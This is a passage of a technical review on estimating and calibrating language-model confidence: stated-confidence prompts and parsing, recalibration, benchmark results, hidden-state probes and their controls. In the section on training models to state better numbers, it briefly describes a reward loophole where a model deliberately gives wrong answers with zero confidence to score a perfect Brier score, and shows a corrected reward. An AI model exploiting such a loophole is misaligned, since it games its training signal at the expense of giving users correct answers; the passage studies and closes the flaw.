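Platt scaling, fitted to log loss on the same labelled answers that the probe uses, is a fair baseline for a probe. It has only two parameters, can handle a dataset that the model mostly gets wrong, and leaves AUROC unchanged, so any difference in ranking between the probe and the baseline comes from the underlying score. Temperature scaling is also worth including because many papers report it, and its results should be accompanied by the fitted T, the objective and where T is applied. If there are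 thousands of labels, isotonic regression can show whether the shape of Platt's curve limits the baseline's performance.

The choice of raw score matters as much as the mapping used to recalibrate it. For multiple choice, the score should be the normalised probability of the chosen letter, averaged over several option orders if the budget allows. For free text, neither length-normalised probability nor P(True) is reliably better, so researchers should recalibrate both and use the recalibration questions to choose between them.

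When the base model is public, BaseCal-ReEval followed by Platt scaling is also worth including in the comparison. On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of about 0.03 with temperature scaling and 0.04 with BaseCal-ReEval, but Brier scores of 0.202 and 0.147. Because calibration was so similar, most of the difference in Brier score must come from resolution, or how well the scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones. This suggests that the base model's probabilities carry information that the tuned model's scores lack. Tan and colleagues did not add labels to BaseCal, so it is unknown how much BaseCal-ReEval with Platt scaling would narrow the gap to a probe. Answer frequency should appear in a separate row with the extra compute it needs, because a probe that performs worse than answer frequency with ten extra responses per question may still be the better choice for a system that can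 generate only one.

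## Stated confidence as a baseline

Researchers can get a stated confidence from any model, but they can easily build this baseline badly, because the result depends on how they prompt for the number, how they parse the reply, and whether they recalibrate the number afterwards.

### Ways to ask

Asking for the answer and a probability in the same reply takes the least compute, but the request for a probability can change the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, put the same questions to five models twice, once also asking for a probability and once asking for only a short guess. The two answers differed on about 60% of the questions, although many probably differed only in wording. Asking for the probability in a second turn leaves the answer unchanged, so a probe, the token probabilities and the stated probability can all score the same text, but it requires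 a second call for every answer.

A prompt can also offer labels such as "almost certain" and "unlikely", which the researcher converts to probabilities using a fixed table. Labels are easy to parse but allow only a few distinct scores, and Ghosh and colleagues found little agreement between labels and other formats. The researcher can also request several candidate answers with a probability for each and keep the most probable one. The model can reason before it gives a number, or the researcher can sample several replies and average their numbers.

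*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compared several of these formats on four text-classification tasks. Two were to classify the sentiment of film reviews, one was to classify questions by topic, and one was to decide whether a product matches a search.

| Format | Qwen3-32B: AUROC | ECE | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: AUROC | ECE |
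|---|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 0.661 | 0.235 | 0.691 | 0.184 |
| One number, after reasoning | 0.659 | 0.217 | 0.707 | 0.182 |
| Two guesses with probabilities | 0.689 | 0.202 | 0.710 | 0.131 |
| Mean of four sampled numbers | 0.678 | 0.238 | 0.705 | 0.187 |

Asking for two guesses gave the best AUROC and ECE for both models. For Qwen3-32B it used 2.3 times as many tokens as asking for the label alone, compared with 1.7 times for one number and 6.8 times for four samples. Averaging improved the ranking but not the calibration, since the mean of several overconfident numbers is still overconfident. The formats could rank differently on question answering, so a researcher should try two or three of them on the recalibration questions and keep the best.

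### A prompt and its parsing rules

This prompt asks for a short answer and one number:

```
Question: {question}
Reply with two lines and nothing else.
Answer: the shortest complete answer
Confidence: your chance of being right, as an integer percentage
```

A program then has to read replies that do not always follow the format.

1. Remove Markdown before looking for the labels. Ministral-3-8B often put its probability in bold, and Kim and Kang, who did not strip Markdown from answers, kept asterisks in 342 of its 3,837 answers.
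2. Take the answer and the number from their labelled lines. If the model reasons first, use the last match, because the reasoning may contain other numbers.
3. Remove any percent sign and divide by 100. Treat numbers above 100 as missing, and also decimals such as 0.9, which could mean 90% or 0.9%.
4. Flag every number that comes from anywhere else in the reply. When the label was missing, Kim and Kang took the first number between 0 and 1. This rule set 331 of their 19,604 scores, and leaving those out barely changed their results.
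5. Count the failures by cause, such as refusals, replies cut off by a length limit and wrong formats.

Studies handle unreadable replies differently. Tao and colleagues dropped them, which removed 17% of responses on average. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead assigned each one a random option and a confidence of 25%, so that models could not gain by refusing the hardest questions. A random choice among four options is correct 25% of the time on average, so this rule accounts for part of the measured calibration of a model that often refuses. GPT-5 Nano, for example, gave no valid answer in 18.7% of cases.

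### Why the raw number is a weak baseline

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and states one of four numbers each time.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 300 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 300 | 195 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 90 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Weighting the gaps by group size gives an ECE of 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.25. The Brier score is 0.277. A constant confidence of 0.61, the model's overall accuracy, would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.238, so a probe that had learned only the base rate would beat the raw stated confidence on both metrics.

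Replacing the four stated numbers with 0.75, 0.65, 0.45 and 0.25 brings ECE to 0 on these answers and the Brier score to 0.212. The groups stay in the same order, so AUROC remains 0.68. On another 1,000 answers of the same kind, ECE would be about 0.03, because the accuracies in both samples vary by chance. To improve on this baseline, a probe has to separate correct answers from errors better, for example by distinguishing the 300 correct answers from the 100 errors in the group with a stated confidence of 0.95.

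### Scaling a stated probability

Temperature scaling is easy to misapply to stated confidence, because the method divides logits and a model states probabilities. In *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024) asked models for the probability of each class in a classification task. They showed that the softmax flattens these probabilities if they are treated as logits. A stated probability of 1 becomes 0.73 with two classes, 0.35 with six and 0.04 with sixty.

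A small temperature can undo much of the flattening, but it no longer shows whether the model was overconfident. On film reviews, the stated probabilities were too high, which calls for a temperature above 1, but the fit gave 0.31. Wang and colleagues' solution is to take the logarithm of each stated probability first:

new probabilities = softmax(ln p / T)

With this correction, scaling lowered ECE in all 18 combinations of three models, three datasets and two sampling temperatures. The largest fall was from 0.169 to 0.049, for the open-weight model Mixtral on a task with six emotions. Log loss didn't always improve with ECE. For example, ECE for Claude 3 Sonnet on the same task fell from 0.078 to 0.039, but log loss rose from 2.11 to 2.30. These are older models and none of the tasks is question answering, but the mistake is possible with any model.

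For a single stated confidence, the log-odds take the place of the logarithm. A stated 100% has infinite log-odds, so the researcher must first cap it, for example at 99%. Temperature scaling cannot change the 0.50 in the example above, although only 25% of those answers are correct. Platt scaling works much better, and with a slope of 0.75 and an offset of −1.1 it turns the four numbers into 0.75, 0.63, 0.48 and 0.25, which are close to the accuracies.

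### Coarse numbers and digit weighting

Merdjanovska and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B stated only eight different confidence values for the 872 film reviews in one dataset, and that it stated 95% for more than half of the reviews. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was similarly repetitive. Letting the models reason first did not solve the problem, and using a scale from 0 to 9 made it worse.

When a model states only a few distinct confidence values, a user has few thresholds to choose from. On the film reviews, rejecting the least confident 23.6% of Qwen3-32B's labels left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next threshold rejected 39.7%, so a user who needed 98% accuracy had to discard another 16% of the data for a tiny gain.

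Their repair uses the probabilities of the digits. When a model writes "95", it has also given some probability to other digits in each place, and the new score is the expected value of the number:

confidence = (Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d)) / 100

Suppose the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. Averaging over these probabilities gives 87 from the tens and 3 from the units, so the score is 0.90 instead of the 0.95 given by the most likely digits. With this averaging, Qwen3-32B's scores took at least 630 different values on every dataset, and a user could reach 98% accuracy on the film reviews by rejecting 28.1% of them.

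The method has several limitations:

- It needs log-probabilities, so it is no longer a text-only method. Merdjanovska and colleagues could not apply it to Claude 3.7 Sonnet because the interface they used did not return them.
- It treats the two digits as independent. The interface gives units probabilities only for the tens digit that the model wrote, and a model that had written 8 might have preferred different units. Merdjanovska and colleagues expect little error from this, since the tens digit matters most.
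- It assumes one token per digit. A tokenizer with a single token for "95" would need a different formula.
- It has no place for 100. Any probability on an initial 1 counts as ten, even if the model was about to write two zeros.

Digit weighting raised AUROC only from 0.661 to 0.670 and left ECE at 0.234, so the score still needs recalibration. It raised the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC) more, from 0.713 to 0.736. AUARC is the accuracy of the remaining answers averaged over all rejection rates.

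The ranking of methods can depend on how a program joins the points of that curve. In the example of 1,000 answers, the strictest threshold keeps only the 0.95 group, which rejects 60% of the answers and gives an accuracy of 75%. By convention, the curve ends at an accuracy of 100% when the user rejects everything. A straight line between these two points gives the method an average accuracy of 87.5% over the last 40% of the curve, although no threshold achieves that accuracy. Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend steps, which hold accuracy at 75% until the end. For Qwen3-32B, changing from lines to steps moved answer frequency over four samples from first of five methods, with a score of 0.808, to last, with 0.683. The score for raw stated confidence fell from 0.758 to 0.713, while the score for token probability stayed at 0.723.

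### The same answers under different protocols

Kim and Kang asked how much a comparison between stated confidence and token probability depends on how researchers measure the two. They used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four datasets: TriviaQA, SciQ (science questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and four MMLU subjects. Each of the 20 model-dataset pairs has 734 to 1,155 questions. They used a single prompt to get both the answer and the stated confidence. They then kept the answer, stated confidence and correctness label fixed, and varied the text placed before the answer when computing its length-normalised token probability.

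| Text before the answer | Mean token score | Token AUROC | AUROC lead of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question, ending in "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.568 | +0.134 |
| Bare question, with "Answer:" opening the model's reply | 0.185 | 0.549 | +0.153 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.722 | −0.019 |
| The confidence prompt that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.757 | −0.055 |

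Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 throughout, so it ranked answers better than token probability after a bare question and worse after the original prompt. From the first row to the last, the difference between the two methods changed by an average of 0.189 in AUROC, more than its average size of 0.145 after a bare question. In ECE it changed by 0.287, compared with an average size of 0.304. The 95% interval for the change excluded zero in 19 of the 20 combinations for ECE and 17 for AUROC. Under each metric, the better method changed in eight combinations, counting only those where the intervals showed one method to be better both times.

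Token AUROC was higher after the confidence prompt than after a bare question in all 20 combinations, but ECE moved in no consistent direction. Token scores were mostly too low after the bare question and too high in every combination after the confidence prompt. Higher scores tend to be closer to the truth when a model is usually right, but further from it when the model is usually wrong. The changes in ECE nearly cancelled out, so the average was almost the same after both prompts (0.309 and 0.308).

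Most of the shift came from the instruction to give a short guess. A chat model that receives only a question will probably start a full sentence, so a two-word answer is improbable there even when the model is sure of it. If the comparison starts from a prompt with the instruction instead, the difference shifts by only 0.113 in ECE and 0.050 in AUROC, and the winner does not clearly change in any combination. The larger figures are mainly a reason not to score answers after a bare question. The shift was at least as large in four models of 14 to 72 billion parameters, so it is not specific to small models, but it was smaller in base models.

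Kim and Kang varied other parts of the protocol as well:

| Change | Average movement in the ECE difference |
|---|---|
| Exact match instead of a looser correctness rule, after a bare question | 0.181 |
| The same, after the confidence prompt | 0.005 |
| First-token probability instead of the length-normalised score | 0.054 to 0.060 |
| A different estimator of calibration error | 0.027 or less |

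Grading by exact match lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points on the three datasets where it was tested. This brought accuracy closer to the low token scores that follow a bare question and further from the high stated scores. After the confidence prompt, both scores were already too high, so the stricter rule worsened their calibration about equally. When the models chose among lettered options, the context had little effect for four of the five models and never changed which method had the better AUROC.

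Kim and Kang recommend that a system scoring its own answers compute token probability in the prompt that produced the answer. In that prompt, token probability ranks answers better than stated confidence does, by 0.055. Their comparison uses raw scores, so recalibrating both methods would remove most of the ECE difference. A recalibration mapping fitted in one context also fails in another. The models answered without reasoning and were graded by string matching, so the figures may not apply to reasoning models.

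### Stated numbers and hedging in 80 models

Tao and colleagues compared three confidence scores that need only one response, testing 80 models on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro. In a single prompt, they asked for a short analysis, an option letter, a confidence from 0 to 100, and wording that conveyed any doubt. The scores were the length-normalised probability of the response, the stated number, and a hedging score. To get the hedging score, they had another model, Llama 4 Maverick, rate how certain the response's language was with the number removed.

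Averaged over all models, the hedging score was best on both ECE and AUROC, by roughly 10%. The average conceals a difference between strong and weak models:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, stated number | AUROC, hedging | ECE, stated number | ECE, hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 17.5% | 0.513 | 0.754 | 0.782 | 0.298 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.9% | 0.599 | 0.755 | 0.361 | 0.334 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.748 | 0.748 | 0.176 | 0.166 |
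| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.6% | 0.776 | 0.741 | 0.055 | 0.094 |

Tao and colleagues attribute part of the lead among small models to responses that ignored the instructions, which were common and which the judge gave low confidence. Many of these responses were wrong, so the score ranked them correctly without measuring any expressed doubt. The judge may also have recognised some wrong answers itself, since it scored 78.7% on the same benchmark. Tao and colleagues tested only how it interprets hedging words.

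The token baseline was weaker than it could have been because it averaged over the whole response, including the analysis, instead of using only the option letter. It still had the lowest ECE of the three for GPT-4.1, at 0.074. The ranking of methods therefore doesn't justify replacing a recalibrated stated number with a hedging judge, but a judge is worth adding as a separate baseline when the model's replies contain prose.

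Across the models, the rank correlation between ECE and AUROC was low, and close to zero for the hedging score. For example, Phi-4-reasoning was 91.5% accurate, and its stated confidence had a good ECE (0.075) but a poor AUROC (0.578).

### Closed frontier models

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on ConfidenceBench, a private set of 200 four-option questions. A quarter of the questions test spatial reasoning, a quarter precise arithmetic and a quarter the recall of exact words from books. The remaining 50 are "unknowable" without having seen a particular object or event, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times.

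The best Brier score was 0.103, which Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared. The benchmark compares every model with 0.1875, the Brier score of random guesses at 25% confidence, and five models did worse than that. A constant equal to each model's own accuracy is a fairer comparison:

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score of the constant | Brier skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.44 |
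| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.48 |

Opus 4.6 and Gemini are tied for the best Brier score, but Opus 4.6 gains more from its confidence and Gemini more from its accuracy. Opus 4.1 is one of the five models that fail the benchmark's comparison, yet its stated confidence is more useful than assigning the same confidence to every question. Some of the skill comes from telling the four kinds of question apart, which is easier than spotting errors within one kind.

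With 200 questions, a model's accuracy has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated score spread evenly over ten bins would have an expected ECE of 0.07 on 200 answers, and the best models' ECEs were 0.067 to 0.09. The standard deviations that ffrench-Constant and colleagues report come from repeating the same 200 questions, so they don't include the uncertainty from the choice of questions. The benchmark can distinguish Opus 4.6 from Flash-Lite, but not reliably from GPT-5, whose ECE was 0.117 at its standard reasoning setting.

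The human comparison uses one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question and got a Brier score of 0.105. The volunteer's reported accuracies on the four equal-sized categories average 66%, which does not match the reported overall accuracy of 70.5%.

### Why the number departs from internal signals

Rounding seems to explain little of the problem, at least for Qwen3-32B on classification. If the model computed a fine-grained estimate of its chance of being right and then wrote the nearest familiar number, digit weighting should recover much of what rounding loses. In Merdjanovska and colleagues' tests, digit weighting raised AUROC by only 0.009.

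A model's stated confidence depends partly on the prompt. ffrench-Constant and colleagues told the models that 25 meant a random guess among four options. On the unknowable questions, models often stated 25% even though they were right far more often than that. Almost all of Flash-Lite's numbers were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%. ffrench-Constant and colleagues accept that stated probabilities may partly reflect instruction-following.

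Stated confidence also depends only weakly on which answer the model is rating. Kim and Kang inserted answers they had chosen into the model's reply and let the model write only the probability. On TriviaQA, the dataset's main form of a correct answer got 0.114 more confidence on average than the first listed alternative form, although both were right. Across the datasets, a correct answer got only 0.056 more than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. The correct answer got the lower number in 22% of pairs and the same number in 46%. Counting ties as half, the correct answer ranked higher 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

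Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 on the models' own answers, probably more because it was lower on hard questions than because it was lower for wrong answers to the same question. The answer still had some effect, since an answer taken from an unrelated question got an average confidence of only 0.183. The models also gave their own wrong answers 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answers, although they weren't told which model wrote each answer.

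Other confidence methods share this weakness. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tests whether scores stay the same when a prompt or answer is reworded and change when the answer's meaning changes. According to the abstract listed by MCML, a machine-learning centre in Munich, most methods do well on the rewording test but poorly at distinguishing answers with different meanings, possibly because they make little use of information from the generation process.

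Tao and colleagues also cite Ji and colleagues (2025), who found a linear feature in hidden states that governs how much uncertainty a model expresses in words. If changing that feature makes a model sound more or less sure, the confidence it expresses can differ from what else its hidden states record about the answer. These results show only that unreliable stated confidence is poor evidence that a model lacks a better estimate, not that its hidden states contain one.

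### Training models to state better numbers

Fine-tuning can improve the stated number itself. Researchers can train the model to write a target number, such as the share of sampled answers to the question that are correct, or a probe's score, as Xi and colleagues did. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) is an early example that fine-tuned GPT-3 on arithmetic questions, using its accuracy on each type of question as the target.

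Reinforcement learning can instead reward the model for a good Brier score, but that reward alone has a loophole. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 has a perfect Brier score. Adding a point for correctness removes the loophole:

reward = y − (p − y)²

Here y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the stated confidence. If an answer has probability q of being correct, the expected reward is highest at p = q, where it equals q − q(1 − q) = q². The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating q as its confidence.

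General post-training may also help. Tao and colleagues found that instruction-tuned Qwen3 models had lower ECE and higher AUROC than base models on all three of their scores. Müller and colleagues, however, found that tuning generally worsened the calibration of probabilities over option letters. The two results are compatible because the Qwen3 comparison depends on a long response format, which base models follow poorly.

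A model fine-tuned to state its confidence has learned from labelled questions, so a fair comparison must give the probe the same ones. Fine-tuning can also change the model's answers, and therefore the proportion that are correct. To compare methods on the same answers, researchers can have the original model answer the questions and use the fine-tuned copy only to rate those answers. This requires access to fine-tuning, so for most closed models the strongest practical baseline is stated confidence elicited with a tested prompt and recalibrated by Platt scaling.

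## Building an internal-state method and its controls

A researcher who has the model's weights can train a confidence score on its hidden states. The simplest method is a linear probe, a logistic regression with one weight for each number in the hidden state.

### A linear probe, step by step

1. Have the model answer the questions, with the prompt and sampling settings it will have in use, and grade each answer as correct or incorrect.
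2. Run each question and answer through the model again and save the hidden state at one chosen token, for every layer. For Qwen3-14B's 40 layers, this takes about 0.4 MB per answer in 16-bit precision, or 4 GB for 10,000 answers.
3. Standardise each number, using its mean and standard deviation over the training answers.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the training answers, with a penalty on large weights.
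5. Repeat step 4 for each layer and for several strengths of penalty, and keep the combination with the lowest log loss on validation questions.
6. Freeze everything and score the test answers.

For a hidden state h, the score p is:

xⱼ = (hⱼ − mⱼ) / sⱼ

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ + b)))

Here mⱼ and sⱼ are the mean and standard deviation from step 3, wⱼ is the weight of entry j, and b is an offset. Fitting minimises the log loss plus λ Σⱼ wⱼ², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty limits overfitting, but a very strong one shrinks the weights to zero, so every score becomes the base rate.

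The penalty is also a reason to standardise the entries. Suppose one entry has a standard deviation of 50 and another 0.5. For a change of one standard deviation to move the log-odds by 1, the first needs a weight of 0.02 and the second a weight of 2. Without standardisation, the penalty on the second weight would be 10,000 times as large, although both entries are equally useful.

Studies differ in how they choose the layer. *LUMOS* (2026) fits a standardised logistic regression at every layer and chooses the layer with the highest AUROC on development data. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) recalibrates the probe at each layer and chooses the layer with the lowest log loss. Log loss is the better criterion for a confidence score because it also penalises miscalibration. The second study notes, however, that its log loss is not an independent estimate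 of calibration, because it fits the recalibration and chooses the layer on the same data.

A smaller search carries less risk of choosing a layer by luck. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) tries only the first, middle and last layers, at two token positions each.

### Why the scores arrive partly calibrated

When fitting reaches the lowest log loss, the derivative with respect to the offset b is zero, which means that

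Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0

The average score on the training answers therefore equals the accuracy on those answers, as long as the penalty leaves out b. Without a penalty on the weights, Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢⱼ is also zero for every entry j of the hidden state, so the errors have no linear relation to any entry. Training thus gives a raw probe a round of recalibration that raw stated confidence hasn't had.

Log loss rewards true probabilities, as does any other proper scoring rule. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the reasoning of two Qwen3 models and found that it was calibrated on new problems before any temperature scaling. A version trained on the Brier score gave similar results.

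These properties hold exactly only for the training answers. An overfitted probe is too confident on new answers, even those from the same dataset. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, the raw ECE was 0.141 for a linear probe and 0.125 for a small neural network. Platt scaling lowered these to 0.072 and 0.039, so training alone had not fully calibrated either probe.

The training answers for a confidence score should also keep their natural proportions of correct and incorrect. *LUMOS* trains on one correct and one incorrect answer per question, which suits its aim of measuring what a model has retained but gives the probe a base rate of 50%. If the model is right on only 6.6% of questions, as Qwen3-14B is on SimpleQA-Verified, the log-odds of every score need to fall by 2.65, so a score of 0.5 becomes 0.066 and a score of 0.9 becomes 0.39. Weighting the two classes equally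 in the regression, a common software option, causes the same error.

### Where to read the hidden state

A hidden state depends only on the text up to its token, so the choice of token determines what the probe can know.

A probe at the last token of the prompt uses the model's internal state after it has processed the question but before it has written anything, so the probe can estimate the chance of a correct answer but not whether a particular answer is right. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for such a probe on 444 programming tasks.

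The hidden state at the last token of the answer can also reflect which answer the model gave. For multiple-choice questions, the researcher can read one vector per option. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) trains a probe to predict whether each option is correct from the hidden state at a token in that option's letter or text.

For a reasoning model, the last token before the final answer comes after all the reasoning. How much it helps to read the internal state there depends on the task. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model that forecasts news events, with retrieved articles in the prompt. Probes that read only to the end of the prompt had an AUROC of about 0.76. The paper's final probe, which read until late in the reasoning, had 0.756. The articles probably explain this, because the model was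 right on 86–94% of questions when they contained the answer and on 26–33% when they didn't. On mathematics, a probe that reads only the prompt should miss more.

A researcher can also add a prompt that asks the model to judge its answer, then read the internal state at the prompt's last token, as *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) does for programs. This requires another forward pass. P(True) is read at the same position, so it belongs in the comparison.

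A probe that reads the model's internal state after the model has written "85% sure" in its reasoning can learn to copy that number. For GLM-4.5-Air, one of the larger models they tested, Sarfati and colleagues removed the 1,213 of 2,960 test responses that contained a probability in the reasoning. The probe's AUROC lead over stated confidence was 0.092 before the removal and 0.110 after, so copying does not explain the lead. The reasoning of a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, often contained a draft of the answer. Only 423 responses had both a usable stated confidence and no draft, and restricting the comparison to these reduced the lead from 0.099 to 0.055, with an interval that included zero. Access to a draft is a problem only if the probe is supposed to work before the model answers, since stated confidence also comes after the answer.

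### Larger classifiers and pooling

SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 classifier, replaces the logistic regression with a small neural network that still takes its input from one layer of an unchanged model. The network has three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, according to *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2025). It can learn combinations that a weighted sum can't, for example that one entry signals an error only when another is high. The gain may be small. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a small network beat a linear probe by an average of 0.037 AUROC on medical questions about facts absent from the training data.

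Pooling combines the hidden states of many tokens before the final weighted sum. Sarfati and colleagues compare three kinds, where xₜ is the hidden state at token t and N is the number of tokens:

| Pooling | Formula | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1/N) Σₜ xₜ | A signal spread over the whole text |
| Attention | Σₜ αₜxₜ, where the weights αₜ are a softmax of q·xₜ | A signal at a few tokens, which the learned vector q picks out |
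| Covariance | (1/N) Σₜ (Lᵀxₜ)(Rᵀxₜ)ᵀ | Pairs of features that tend to rise and fall together |

In the last row, L and R are learned matrices that reduce each hidden state to 64 numbers, which gives 4,096 products. On the news questions, attention and covariance probes ranked answers about equally well, but attention probes stayed overconfident and covariance probes were much better calibrated. Both probes used log loss in training, so log loss alone does not guarantee calibration.

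Mean pooling needs only a running average, so it takes no more storage than a single token. The other two need the whole sequence during training. For Qwen3-14B, storing the hidden states from one layer for a 2,000-token answer takes about 20 MB, or about 205 GB for 10,000 such answers.

### Changing the output layer or the model

LitCab adds a learned correction to the model's logits. Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe it as a linear layer that takes the final hidden state h and returns one number per token in the vocabulary. If W is the model's output matrix and A is the learned one, the new logits are

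Wh + Ah = (W + A)h

LitCab in effect learns a second output layer. The confidence score is the answer's length-normalised probability under that layer's logits, so it still depends on how the answer is worded.

LitCab is trained to score a correct answer above several wrong answers to the same question by a fixed margin. This teaches it to rank answers but does not make a score of 0.7 correspond to a 70% chance of being correct, so LitCab needs recalibration more than a probe does. Its training data are also harder to collect than a probe's, because each question needs a correct answer and several wrong ones.

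Calibration-Tuning changes the model, so it is not a probe. After the model answers, a prompt asks whether the proposed answer is correct, with "no" and "yes" as options. Training adjusts the model so that the probability of "yes" matches the grades, using LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and learns small additions to them. A further term in the loss penalises changes in the model's output distribution, so that the model can still generate answers. The result is a trained version of P(True). Because it uses the same labels as a probe, comparing the two shows whether adjusting the model's computation gets more from those labels than only reading its hidden states.

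Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Fall Short*, train every weight in a copy of the model. The copy takes the question and the answer, and a linear layer on its last hidden state gives the confidence. With too much training, its Brier score on other datasets worsened from 0.184 early in training to 0.258. They argue that this overfitting may explain why earlier papers found trained stated confidence better than such estimators. A comparison should therefore use validation data to set the length of training for every method.

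### CCPS

CCPS, from Khanmohammadi and colleagues, starts from the idea that if a model is confident in a token, a small change to its hidden state should not change its choice. The method works on each token of a finished answer:

1. Take the final hidden state h that produced the token and compute the loss −ln P(token).
2. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to h and scale it to length 1. The result, d, is the direction in which the token's probability falls fastest.
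3. Move h by 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 units along d. Pass each new vector through the output layer to get new logits.
4. Compute 75 features from the original and changed outputs.
5. Feed the features to a small neural network that predicts whether the whole answer is correct.

Twelve of the 75 features describe the original output, such as its entropy and the gap between the top two logits. Three describe the perturbation as a whole, including how far h had to move before another token ranked first. The other 60 summarize fifteen quantities by their minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation over the five steps. One quantity, the distance h moved, is the same for every answer, so its four features carry no information.

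For a multiple-choice letter, the network takes one set of features. For longer answers, it slides over the token sequence and keeps its strongest outputs. The first stage of training places correct and incorrect answers in separate regions, and the second fits the probability that an answer is correct, using log loss.

A case with only two tokens shows what the perturbation measures. Let w₁ and w₂ be the rows of the output matrix for the chosen token and its rival. The logit margin is m = (w₁ − w₂)·h, and the gradient points from w₁ towards w₂. A step of size ε then reduces the margin to

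m − ε‖w₁ − w₂‖

If m is 5 and the two rows are 0.5 apart, the five steps give:

| Step size | Margin | Probability of the chosen token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.953 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 12 | −1 | 0.269 |
| 16 | −3 | 0.047 |
| 20 | −5 | 0.007 |

The choice changes at a distance of m/‖w₁ − w₂‖ = 10, which is the original margin divided by a constant for that pair of tokens. In this case, the perturbation provides almost no information beyond the margin. With a full vocabulary, the perturbation's direction depends on all the plausible tokens, so the features can contain more information. But CCPS cannot test whether the model's reasoning was stable, because it perturbs only the last layer, after all that reasoning.

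The natural control is the same network with only the eleven original features that come from the logits. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not report one, though the original entropy ranks highly in their analysis of feature importance. They report lower calibration errors than LitCab or Calibration-Tuning, but without this control it is unclear how much of the gain comes from perturbing the hidden state.

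### Controls

A high AUROC shows that a hidden state predicts correctness, but not where the information comes from. It might come from the question's length or topic, or from something particular to the model's attempt to answer it. Each control replaces one part of the method and keeps the data split the same.

| Control | What changes | What a clear lead over it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Random order for the training labels | A chance fit, or a lead from picking the best layer |
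| Embedding layer | The model's input vectors instead of a later layer | Information in the tokens themselves |
| Bag of words | Word counts from the question | Topic and wording that signal difficulty |
| Visible answer | Length, hesitations, stated score | What anyone could measure in the output |
| External text encoder | Another model's vector for the same text | Difficulty that any good language model can represent |
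| Logit margin | The gap between the top two logits | Information already in the token probabilities |

In the medical study, probes with shuffled labels had a mean AUROC of 0.488 over all layers, against 0.71–0.77 with real labels. But when the best layer was chosen for each model and writing style, shuffled probes reached an AUROC of up to 0.622, so a best-layer result should be compared with the best layer under shuffling. The study concludes that its probe detects correctness rather than spurious structure, but this control can't establish that. Shuffling also breaks the link between correctness and the question's topic or length, so a probe that relied only on those would also pass the control.

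At the embedding layer, the vector for the last token of a chat prompt is usually the same for every question, so a probe trained on it should have an AUROC of 0.5. Ghosh and colleagues used this to catch errors and dropped one combination of model and dataset in which the AUROC reached 0.634. To test whether the words alone predict correctness, the researcher has to average the input vectors over the whole question.

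**Bag of words.** This control represents each question by how often each word occurs, usually with less weight on common words (TF-IDF), and fits a logistic regression. It can learn that questions about minor rivers are hard without knowing anything about the model's attempt. On factual questions, Ghosh and colleagues found that it did about as well as early-layer probes in most cases. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), which predicts ten emotions from short descriptions instead of correctness, shows how much a word count can explain:

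| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Embedding layer | 54.5% |
| Bag of words | 54.6% |
| Best probe | 63.6% |

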